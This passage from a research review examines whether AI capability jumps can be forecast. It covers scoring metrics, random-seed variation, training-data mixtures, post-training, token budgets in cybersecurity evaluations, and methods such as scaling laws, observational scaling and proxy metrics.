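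Schaeffer and colleagues explain why such shifts need not cancel out over a whole test. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on the score depends on whether either was close to beating the right option, so the average probability of wrong options is of little use. Forecasting accuracy would require a prediction for each wrong option on each question. They found that right and wrong options usually gain probability together as compute grows, a pattern such a forecast could use. But for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the team left open whether anyone could extrapolate these trends.

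Part of the weakening in the third step is unavoidable, because a mark that can only be 0 or 1 can't follow compute closely. If every model gets a question wrong up to some scale and right from then on, the pattern is perfectly regular, yet the rank correlation is below 0.75 when the change comes in the first or last quarter of the models. The fall from 90% to 40% is the stronger finding, because the option's share is still a continuous number at that stage and this effect can't explain the fall.

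It also limits the advice that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo drew from their 2023 paper, that continuous scores such as the Brier score would probably be better for forecasting. The later experiments found that the Brier score tracked compute no better than the right option's share of the probability did, and sometimes slightly worse. Both measures depend on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options. Replacing a pass-or-fail mark with a continuous score can make a curve smoother without making it much easier to predict.

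### Thresholds that remained under continuous scores

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found two tests on which a threshold remained even with a continuous score, which suggests that scoring is not the whole explanation. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested copies saved about every 43 billion tokens. When they plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size, the points for all three sizes fell on the same curve on each test.

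On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, models scored no better than chance until the loss reached about 2.2 nats, and then improved gradually. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Du and colleagues suggest that these tests are simply harder, since the other eight involve tasks like understanding a passage or predicting how an everyday scene will end.

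To check whether the scoring had caused the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Under the probability score, performance again stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved before that point, but they argue that this was not progress on the task.

Their reason is that a model can improve its Brier score without getting better at identifying the right answer. Suppose each question on a test has four options, and each option is correct equally often. A model that always puts 100% on option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always puts 25% on every option gets 0.75, half as much, though it is no better at identifying the right answer. Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the score for guessing, and their models beat it only once the loss had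 fallen below the threshold.

Du and colleagues apply the same argument to LaMDA's results. They think only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks where Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had reported smooth progress. This assumes that Schaeffer's team divided the Brier score by the number of options, which Du and colleagues inferred from the size of the published numbers.

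The two sides partly measure different things. A model can learn that an answer should look like a date or a chemical name before it learns which date or name is right. This makes every plausible option more probable, so the model's loss on the correct answer falls smoothly while its ability to choose that answer stays at chance. Du and colleagues cite an earlier study by Xia and colleagues in which right and wrong options both became more probable during training, and the model started to favour the right ones only towards the end. The ability to choose correctly is usually the more relevant measure for someone worried about what a model can do.

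The evidence for thresholds has limits too. Du and colleagues did not try a continuous score on the mathematical problems. These take several steps to solve, so giving credit only for fully correct answers could explain much of the delay before scores rose. The threshold value of 2.2 is specific to their training text and tokenizer, so it can't be applied to another developer's models. Scores also rose gradually after the threshold, whereas other papers describe a sudden jump. Even so, extrapolating from the flat part of the curve would not predict the rise.

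Du and colleagues express this as a rule. A model performs no better than chance while its loss is above a threshold η, and below η its performance improves as the loss falls. Given a scaling law for the loss, one can calculate how large a model must be to reach η. That would make the jump predictable, but they could find η only by training models that crossed it.

### Progress that cancels out

A flat average can also hide two real, opposite trends. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2025) tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten difficulty groups, based on how well the models below the jump had done on each question. The score used only the right option's share of the probability, so it did not depend on how the rest was divided among the wrong options.

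Among the smaller models, scores on the easiest questions first rose and then fell as compute increased, while scores on the hardest questions fell and then recovered. These changes roughly cancelled out, so the overall score hardly changed. The overall score began to rise at about the scale where scores on the easiest questions started improving again. Wu and Lo found similar patterns, to varying degrees, on five BIG-Bench tasks, including arithmetic and questions in Persian.

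Suppose half the questions on a four-option multiple-choice test are easy and half are hard. When a model is scaled up, its accuracy falls from 40% to 30% on the easy half and rises from 10% to 20% on the hard half, so its total score stays at 25%, the same as guessing. When it is scaled up again, accuracy on both halves rises by 20 points, and the total jumps to 45%. Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that the first increase in scale had done nothing.

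Wu and Lo propose that on the hard questions, models first learn an easier task hidden inside the real one, which is also the explanation for some of the U-shaped curves in the inverse scaling contest. One of the hardest MMLU questions asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct answer is from cold to hot without external energy. Models trained with less than about 3 × 10^22 FLOP gave that option an average probability of 18%, the lowest of the four. They gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the word "doesn't" were removed from the question.

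The sorting may exaggerate the early split. Very small models give all options similar probabilities, so their scores barely differ between questions. As models grow more confident, they do better than chance on some questions and worse on others, even if they have learned nothing useful. Labeling the first kind "easy" and the second "hard" would make the two curves move apart. This can't easily explain why both groups improve later. A cleaner test would sort the questions using one set of models and draw the curves from another.

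Wu and Lo's results also count against the view that scoring alone produces the jumps. Under their continuous score, the overall curve for the Persian questions became smooth, but scores on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply after the threshold, so the choice of score left much of the jump on those two tests unexplained.

### When only complete success does harm

*Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. In their survey of the debate, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) argue that both sides rely too heavily on test curves. In the older sense from physics, a property is emergent when a simpler description of the whole system is enough to explain the system's behaviour. A steep test curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of emergence. They propose looking inside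 the model for a compact mechanism that produces the ability, and report that researchers have not yet done this for most of the 137 abilities on Wei's published list.

Whether a jump counts as emergent matters less for forecasting risk. A program that exploits a software flaw either gives the attacker access or doesn't, and a synthesis with one failed stage may yield nothing. All-or-nothing scoring describes such cases fairly, since completing 29 of an attack's 32 steps does not cause 90% of the damage. If a smooth rise in reliability on each step takes a model from completing 3% of attacks to completing 72%, the danger has jumped, even though nothing abrupt happened inside the model.

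The smooth score is still useful because it can show that models are improving while the number of complete successes is zero. A developer who tracks it is less likely to assume that a model is safe because its success rate is flat. Predicting when complete successes will begin also requires knowing what level of partial success leads to them.

The formula for 32 steps assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo themselves say is untrue. At 98% success on each step, it predicts that the model will complete 52% of attempts. Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from 36%, if no attempt contained more than one mistake, to 98%, if all the mistakes fell in the same few attempts. At 90% per step, the range is zero to 90%. A model that can notice and repair its own mistakes would do better than its success on each step suggests.

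The length of the task matters just as much, and a forecaster may not know how long the task will be. At 98% per step, and again assuming independent errors, a model would complete 82% of ten-step tasks but only 13% of hundred-step tasks. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If a model completes 3.4% of its attempts and an attacker can make twenty independent ones without being stopped, there is about a 50% chance that at least one works. An ability that looks negligible in a test with one attempt per task may already be enough for someone who can keep trying.

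To estimate how partial scores convert to complete scores, evaluators need both for the same task, from models that sometimes finish it. For a dangerous task that no model has ever completed, they have to use a conversion estimated from easier tasks, and a smooth trend in partial scores doesn't show whether that conversion still applies.

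## What besides a model's size decides when it gains a capability?

Charts of capability against scale usually show one trained model at each size, so they can't show whether a second model trained the same way would have scored the same. Training involves chance because the random seed, a largely arbitrary number, sets the parameters' starting values and the order of the training text. If another seed could have given a very different score, some of the jumps on those charts are partly due to chance.

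### Two outcomes from one recipe

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured this variation by training small models on arithmetic with many random seeds, 200 at each size for addition and 250 for counting. The addition models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. The counting models learned to write out up to 30 consecutive numbers and were tested on 60. To pass, a model had to learn a method that still worked on problems longer than any it had seen.

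At many sizes, models that differed only in their random seed fell into two groups, with some solving a large share of the longer problems and others almost none. As size increased, a larger share of models succeeded and the successful ones scored higher, and both changes were mostly gradual. The most common score, however, jumped from low to high at a particular size, and a researcher who trains one model per size will usually see a score close to the most common one.

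The shape of a single curve depended on the random seed. On the counting task, results for seed 93 stayed low and then jumped, while those for seed 205 climbed almost in a straight line. Zhao and colleagues chose these two seeds from 250 as extreme examples. A seed has no consistent effect across model sizes, because a larger network has more parameters and the same seed gives it unrelated starting values. Each curve therefore joins results from separate random draws, and it jumps where a success happens to follow a failure.

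Size still set a minimum. In the addition models, highly successful runs appeared abruptly once the network had three layers. Most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes, so someone with one model per size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a measure that changes continuously. All-or-nothing marking, the subject of the dispute over scoring, therefore did not create the groups.

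Chance may even explain some U-shaped curves. As the counting models became wider, their average score fell and then recovered because the share of successful runs dipped. The average among successful runs rose throughout. No one could have spotted this pattern from a single run at each size. The result comes from one artificial task, so it doesn't explain the U-shaped curves in the inverse scaling contest.

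### The same split in a language model

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, and reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values. Then they trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU-style questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

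When test-like questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 models scored near 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they didn't reliably answer with one of the listed options. At 10%, the models split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 scored at about the guessing level or better. The split at 10% also appeared in the models' losses on the test questions, where a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is three times as large, scored at or above the guessing level in all its runs on the 10% mixture.

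Across the 80 seeds, the losses on the training text were distributed around a single smooth peak, so a developer who watched only the loss could not have told the failed runs from the successful ones.

The two groups differed mostly in whether a model had relearned the multiple-choice format, since many of the successful models barely beat guessing. The 80 versions also started with nearly all the same parameters, so resetting two layers is a poor substitute for 80 full training runs. The models were small, and the training mixtures were chosen to be near the point where the ability is only just learnable.

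Zhao and colleagues avoided the resets in another experiment, though with still smaller models and artificial sentences. They trained models from scratch to turn statements into questions. For "the cat that can swim is asleep", the right rule moves the main verb to the front ("is the cat that can swim asleep?"), while a cruder rule moves the first auxiliary verb and produces nonsense. Both rules fit the training questions. Models with three layers scored around 70% on sentences that told the rules apart. With six layers, most of the models trained from 80 random seeds scored 100% and some scored 0%. Here, each larger model followed one rule more consistently, but the larger models differed more from each other.

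### When the first success comes

A made-up example shows what this means for dating a capability. Suppose that a developer trains one model at each of four sizes, that the runs are independent, and that the chance of success rises steadily with size:

| Size | Chance that a run succeeds | Chance that the first success comes at this size |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 40% | 80% × 40% = 32% |
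| Third | 60% | 80% × 60% × 60% = 29% |
| Largest | 80% | 80% × 60% × 40% × 80% = 15% |

In the remaining 4% of cases, the developer never sees a success. No size has more than about a one-in-three chance of being where the capability first appears, even though the developer uses the same method every time. If each size takes ten times the compute of the one before, and compute grows fivefold a year as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates, neighbouring sizes are about 17 months apart. Luck alone could then move the first success by several years.

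The record may also look irregular, as if a capability had come and gone, because there is a 39% chance that at least one model fails after a smaller one has succeeded. Training three models instead of one at the smallest size would raise the chance of at least one success there from 20% to 49%. At the frontier, though, two extra runs are an expensive way to get an earlier warning.

The odds depend on whether the runs are independent. A developer reuses data and settings from one size to the next, and if the same good or bad luck carried over completely, there would be a 20% chance of the first success at each of the four sizes and a 20% chance of no success at any of them.

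### How much full training runs differ

Evidence from complete pretraining runs is more reassuring. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied runs with ten random seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was largely consistent across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size and with sudden loss spikes during training.

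The search for outliers covered four tests on which every model already beat chance. On several harder tests, all the models were guessing, so there was no breakthrough whose timing could be compared across random seeds. Models with similar scores also gave rather different answers. Their agreement on individual questions settled at about 0.5, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

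Larger models show the same contrast between averages and narrower abilities. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over a set of tests, while their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples, can be less stable. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the fine-tuning seed moved scores by roughly twice the uncertainty from the limited number of test questions.

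So chance probably has little effect on a frontier model's average score across many tests. It could still matter a great deal for an ability that the model is only just large enough to learn. Nobody knows how often that happens at the frontier, because finding out would mean repeating training runs, which is too expensive.

### The mixture of training data

Whether a model can learn a subject near the limit of its ability depends partly on how often that subject comes up in its training text. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* with invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. They trained models on the biographies mixed with ordinary web text and checked how many details the models could recall.

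Models with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% or less of the training text, but recalled 80% of the biographical details when the share was 40%. These models had the same size and number of training tokens, and therefore the same training compute, so a chart of capability against compute would show both results at the same compute level. The model size needed for the jump fell as the share of biographies rose. The jump also appeared in the loss on the biographies, so pass-or-fail scoring did not cause it.

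Longer training barely helped below the threshold. Gu and colleagues trained a model with 70 million parameters on 16 times as much text, with biographies making up 20% of it. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times, but the model still recalled almost nothing.

Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and training tends to use it where it lowers the total loss most. For web text, suppose the reducible loss follows the power law A/M^α, where M is the model's capacity. One more unit of capacity then lowers it by about αA/M^(α+1), an amount that shrinks as the model grows. Storing a fact lowers the loss in proportion to how often the fact appears. In a small model, web text gives the better return and the biographies get nothing. Once the return on web text has fallen below the return on the facts, the biographies become worth storing, and since they are all about equally common,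 the model learns most of them at nearly the same size. The minimum frequency f at which a model learns a fact is therefore

f ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

Gu and colleagues checked this with biographies of varying frequency. They used the web-text loss to estimate α at 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283, and they measured 1.152. At the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times rarer. A similar rule roughly held for real facts in three families of open models, though the slope differed between families. For this test, they used Wikipedia page views to approximate how often each fact appears in the training text.

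Removing training data can, surprisingly, raise a model's accuracy. A 410-million-parameter model had failed to learn a set of 1.28 million biographies. Keeping only 56% of them made each remaining one appear more often in training, and accuracy rose from near zero to 40%. When 62.5% were kept, accuracy was still near zero.

Anyone who knows the mixture can in principle predict these sharp jumps, but outside forecasters usually don't know it because developers rarely publish it. Real training text is much less uniform than invented biographies. Some facts and skills are common and others rare, so their thresholds are spread out and the overall curve may look smooth. Gu and colleagues found a similar jump in one simple skill, calculating the slope of a line between two points, but they left more complex reasoning to later work. For a narrow subject that makes up a small part of the training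 text, a test on small models may be almost useless for predicting how a larger one will perform.

When a model gains a capability also depends on how testers ask for it, because a model may store a fact long before it can use it in every kind of question. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) records when a model became competent at different question formats during one pretraining run. The model could complete a sentence with the right fact after 70,000 training steps and answer ordinary multiple-choice questions after 99,000. Multiple-choice questions containing a negation took 868,000.

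### Training after the main run

Post-training can close such gaps with little compute. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models (models with no declared post-training) ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

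Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 worked problems for GSM8K, none of it from the tests. The gap between old and new models shrank to a statistically insignificant half a point on each test. Older models gained far more than newer ones, and some rose from chance-level scores to well above chance. The researchers conclude that newer models did better mainly because their training had already included more material resembling the tests.

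The models trained three times on the 30 million tokens of multiple-choice material. For a model pretrained on 300 billion tokens, that adds 0.03% to the training compute. After this training, models performed above chance at much smaller scales, and their performance followed a cleaner trend. A model that looks incapable may therefore need only a little fine-tuning to gain a capability.

It is less clear how much the models learned during fine-tuning and how much they could already do. For MMLU, which mainly tests knowledge, practice with the format is the more natural explanation. For GSM8K, the models could well have learned some mathematics from the 600,000 worked problems. Anyone assessing the risk from an openly available model may not need to settle this, because a person who fine-tunes the model gets the same capabilities either way.

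### How far apart models with equal compute can be

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collected scores for about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026, most of them versions that other people had post-trained. For each amount of pretraining compute, it estimated the score that 98% of models stay below. At 10^24 FLOP, that score was 83% on IFEval (a test of following precise instructions), 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 54% on the hardest level of MATH (a set of competition problems). The paper uses this upper boundary for forecasting, but the boundary doesn't show how far below it scores fall.

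How far base models fall below the upper boundary for post-trained models depends on the task. They came close to it on MMLU-Pro but fell well short on MATH and IFEval, where post-training made up much of the difference. Base models trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less, while the boundary rose much more consistently with compute. Compute therefore seems to predict what a model can achieve after good post-training better than what it can do straight after pretraining.

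The widest spread in scores that Zhang and colleagues describe is among versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, that all start from the same pretraining run. The best version scored 48% on the hardest MATH problems, and the next best scored 8%. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the two best scores were 83% and 36%. The top version has "Benchmaxx" in its name, which suggests that its makers were aiming for high test scores. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they note that other teams usually reproduce a real improvement, while an isolated spike may come from overfitting or leaked test questions. The gap is therefore a reason to be cautious about test scores, not proof of a sixfold difference in mathematical ability.

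Changes over time are harder to attribute to one unusual model. Zhang and colleagues estimated the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters at the beginning and end of their data. It rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. This comparison holds size constant but not compute. By the usual formula, a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10^22 FLOP to train on 1 trillion tokens and ten times as much on 10 trillion, so some of the rise may come from longer training. Even so, a forecast that 13 billion parameters were too few for competition mathematics would have been badly wrong within about four years.

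### Computation spent on the answer

A trained model can also do more if it has longer to work. Developers and users set a budget of tokens for each task, and the model uses them to reason, try commands and correct its mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that models' success on its short cybersecurity tasks rose steadily with this budget. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some of these took as many as 50 million. On software engineering tasks, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

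Longer attacks show the same effect. AISI built a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, and a separate industrial control system, where it takes seven. It tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. AISI reports that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no special skill to get this improvement. A 59% gain would take a model from an average of 10 completed steps to about 16 without a new pretraining run.

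Progress between models was even larger. With a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Both pretraining and post-training changed between the two models, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The best single attempt completed 22 of the 32 steps.

Longer reasoning lowers accuracy on some tasks, but in AISI's cybersecurity tests, newer models gained more from large token budgets than older ones did. A fixed testing budget therefore becomes more misleading with each generation. An evaluator who stops at 10 million tokens may record a task as beyond a model's ability when the same model could complete it for an attacker who pays for 50 million.

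## Which methods predict task performance, and how far ahead?

Several methods predict a model's score on a familiar test to within a few percentage points, even though chance, training data and later training all affect what the model can do. Researchers usually check such a method by fitting a formula to small or weak models and comparing its predictions with the scores of models left out of the fit. In one of the best results, a formula with two constants per test predicted scores on twelve tests with an average error of about 2 points, for models that used up to 6.7 times as much compute as any in the fit. In another, formulas published in May 2024 predicted the scores of models released over the following months reasonably well.

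This is good evidence that many scores are predictable. But every method relies on a signal that is already visible, such as above-chance scores in smaller models, the new model's results on other tests, or the first part of its training run. A method gives early warning of a risk only if that signal appears well before the ability does.

### From compute to a score, in two steps or one

The usual method predicts the loss from compute and then the score from the loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes the version Meta used for Llama 3, which predicted the loss on the correct answers from training compute and then converted that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. OpenAI had used a more direct method for GPT-4. It fitted a power law to smaller models' results on HumanEval, a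 set of programming problems, and extrapolated from runs with about a thousandth of the compute. It measured the logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over problems. This average followed a smooth trend, although a larger model could do worse than a smaller one on some individual problems.

Krajewski and colleagues, a team at Apple, also skip the loss. Their formula is

−log Q = A/C^α

C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately to each test. Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. With four options per question, guessing scores 25% on average, so a score of 40% gives a Q of (40 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 0.2.

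If α is 0.3, ten times the compute roughly halves −log Q, which raises the score from 40% to 59%. Another tenfold increase raises it to 75%. A model with a tenth of the compute of the 40% model would score 28%, and one with a hundredth would score 25.1%, which looks like guessing. One smooth formula can therefore produce a flat stretch followed by a steep rise, just as all-or-nothing scoring does on long tasks.

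Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of larger ones. The error averaged 2.0 points, but it was 0.5 on SciQ, a science quiz, and 5.6 on the GSM8K word problems. On LBPP, another programming test, the error was 1.5 points, which was 13% of the actual score because scores were low. If compute grows fivefold a year, a 6.7-fold increase takes about 14 months.

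A more flexible formula, with six constants and room for one bend in the trend, had an average error of 2.5 points. Each formula was more accurate on six of the twelve tests, so there is little evidence that the simpler one is better. The direct formula had a clearer advantage over two-step prediction. In a separate comparison, its average error was 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this difference to errors in the predicted loss that grow in the second step. But the two-step curves also fitted the smaller models less closely on average, so some of the extra error may come from curves of the wrong shape.

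The formula also extends to repeated attempts at programming problems. For a given model, −log Q fell as a power law in the number of attempts, and it fell faster for models with more compute. On held-out HumanEval results, which included larger models and more attempts than the data used for the fit, the average error was 2.8 points. A similar fit could help estimate what an attacker who keeps trying might achieve, though the evidence so far comes from ordinary programming exercises.

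The method is of little use at the start of a curve. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because such scores were too noisy. In the example above, that would exclude the models at 25.1% and 28%, so a forecaster would have nothing to fit until a model reached 30%. The compute needed for reliable predictions also differed from test to test. These limits help explain why the formula can work so well on popular tests even though Lourie, Hu and Cho found smooth trends on only 39% of theirs.

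A fit also applies only to one way of building models. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 alone, the models scored near chance on code and mathematics. None of their models had post-training, and the largest was trained with about an eighth of GPT-3's compute.

*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) shows that a fit can transfer poorly between model families. Its formula multiplies two terms that rise and level off, one for training compute and one for prompt length, and adds a penalty for prompts longer than the model can handle. The researchers fitted it to 12 versions of two Llama-2 models. For the larger Llama-2-70B, the errors were 0.2 points on arithmetic, 3.1 on common sense and 2.5 on translation. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the formula underestimated the common-sense score by 26 points. For Gemma-2-27B,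 which took 13 times as much compute as any model in the fit, it overestimated that score by 10 points.

### Placing different models on the same scale

A model family usually has only three to five sizes, too few to fit a reliable curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, therefore pooled 77 public models from 21 families. They collected each model's scores on eight standard tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval.

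Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so the eight scores partly repeat the same information. Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with a few combined ones, and found that three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation. The first number alone accounts for nearly 80%. It is a weighted average of all the test scores and works as a measure of general ability. The other two emphasise reasoning and programming.

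To predict the score on a new task, they fit

score = σ(b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃ + a)

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's three numbers, and the other letters are constants estimated from weaker models. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. To make the results easier to interpret, the sum in brackets is converted into the training compute that the Llama-2 family would need to match the model. On a word-unscrambling task, the formula gives a score of 9% for a model equivalent to Llama-2-7B, 44% at ten times that compute and 85% at a hundred times.

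Ruan and colleagues tested this on tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, including three-digit subtraction and questions in Persian. For the tasks without arithmetic, they fitted the formula to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. For arithmetic, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that because many of the smaller models were already close to perfect. The predicted curves closely followed the held-out scores, often even when the models used for fitting were only slightly better than chance. Predictions from training compute alone were much worse, probably because some model families are far more capable than others trained with the same compute.

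Predictions were less accurate for a task that involved writing words in phonetic symbols. Ruan and colleagues suspect that the eight standard tests don't cover the skills this task requires. The same problem could arise with a dangerous ability that depends on specialised knowledge, because a model's general ability might not predict it well.

They also predicted scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model takes actions over many rounds. Formulas fitted to weaker models accurately predicted the overall scores of the held-out top 10%, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. Both formulas gave programming ability a large weight. This is the most relevant result for long tasks, but it is based on only one or two held-out models per test and on averages over many tasks. When they held out the top 20% on AgentBench, the formula somewhat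 underestimated the stronger models.

All these predictions start from the new model's scores on the standard tests, so the model must already exist. To forecast the performance of a model that nobody has trained, one would first have to predict its three numbers from compute. This is possible in principle, because within a family the first number rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. However, when Ruan and colleagues predicted task scores from compute within a single family, the extrapolation was accurate on one task and inaccurate on another for both Qwen1.5 and OPT, two families of open models.

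### Learning the pattern from past results

Forecasters can also train a machine-learning program to predict scores from past results. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) did this in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, using 56,143 BIG-Bench results from 51 models in six families. The inputs were the model's family and size, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt. On results held out at random, the best predictors explained more than 95% of the variation in scores, with a typical error below 5 points.

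Random selection makes this an easy test, because the predictor may already have seen a model's scores with one and three worked examples when it has to predict the same model's score with two. When Ye and colleagues held out whole model families and whole tasks together, the share of variation explained fell to 86%. Larger models were also harder to predict.

In the random test, emergent tasks were nearly as predictable as the rest, at 94% against 95%. Ye and colleagues suggest that the predictor's training data often included the same jump in another model family or with a different number of examples. Past results can therefore help predict when a second developer's model will gain an ability, but they are much less useful for predicting when any model will first gain it.

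In 2026, Hu and colleagues built a neural network that predicts a model's test scores over the last 80% of a training run. It uses the model's scores over the first 20%, along with the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 individual tokens. They trained it on 144 public pretraining runs, each with scores on 66 tests. Its average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy. It also picked the better of two models 77% of the time, compared with about 64% for the S-shaped curve.

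The S-shaped curve was given the true future loss but not the early scores of the run it was predicting, and those scores turn out to matter most. Across the ten tests reported separately, the curve had an average error of 3.6 points and the full network 1.8. A version of the network given only the early scores, with no token probabilities, had an average error of 2.1. Carrying the latest observed score forward unchanged would be a harder baseline to beat, but the paper does not list it.

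The network also gives a range for each forecast. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 78% of the time, so its stated uncertainty was about right. It was trained on runs of models with at most 1 billion parameters, but it still outperformed the other methods on models with up to 12 billion. Those forecasts used data from the first fifth of the larger model's run. A developer could therefore use the network during training to spot an ability before it appears, but not to decide in advance whether a run is safe to start.

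### Looking for progress in models that still fail

Test scores show little about progress on a hard task that no model can complete. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) instead measure how well a model predicts each token of an expert's written solution. One measure is whether the expert's token is among the model's five most likely choices, and another is how uncertain the model is. They average each of ten such measures in eight ways that emphasise different tokens, which gives 80 proxy scores. The test takes little compute because the model doesn't have to produce an answer.

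Patel and colleagues used these scores to rank 18 models on six difficult tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. They used four tests to fit the combination of proxies and checked the ranking on the other two. The predicted and actual orders had an average correlation of 0.81, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. Ranking the models by their loss on general web text gave only 0.36. Some of that gap comes from the fitting, since the combined score was fitted to real test results and the loss was not. The best single proxy chosen on the four tests reached 0.54. Many of the models in the check had also been used to fit the combination, so the check was mainly of new tests rather than new models.

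Patel and colleagues also made forecasts within training runs. The proxy scores followed power laws as training continued, so the team could extrapolate accuracy over an 18-fold increase in compute with roughly half the error of existing methods.

For a dangerous task, evaluators could write out a solution and track how well each new model predicts it, long before any model succeeds. This might give an earlier warning than counting complete successes. However, a model predicting an expert's solution is given the correct text after every wrong prediction, while one early mistake can ruin everything that follows when the model works alone. Evaluators can therefore use this measure to tell that a model is getting closer to success, but not how close it is.

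Fine-tuning could also reveal an ability early, since it let models tested by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues beat chance at much smaller scales. Researchers could fine-tune several small models on a task, find the size at which they begin to succeed, and use that to estimate when larger models will succeed without fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues proposed this kind of forecast in 2024. But fine-tuning may teach the ability as well as reveal it, which would make the forecast too early.

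### When equal loss means equal ability

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues cite evidence from Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same text to the same loss tend to have similar abilities, even if they differ in design or in how they divide text into tokens. Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity-capability correspondence, since perplexity is another way to express the loss.

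Suppose a developer trains designs A and B on the same text with the same compute, and A reaches a loss of 2.10 nats while B reaches 2.05. If A would need twice the compute to reach 2.05, then B has the abilities of an A model trained with that much compute, and the developer can choose B without knowing what those abilities are.

The comparison doesn't show what a model with a loss of 1.95 could do. The correspondence implies that A and B would have similar abilities at that loss, but someone has to train a model that far and test it to find out what those abilities are. A new ability might appear just below the lowest loss so far. The ranking also assumes that lower loss brings higher scores, which is false for tasks with inverse scaling, so B would be the worse choice for those tasks.

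The correspondence between loss and task performance requires that the models share their training text. Loss was a poor guide for the models that Patel and colleagues ranked, which came from different families with different data and post-training. Even models trained on the same data can be exceptions, as some were in the experiments on weight decay and random seeds. The correspondence seems most reliable for broad comparisons and less reliable for abilities that a model can only just learn.

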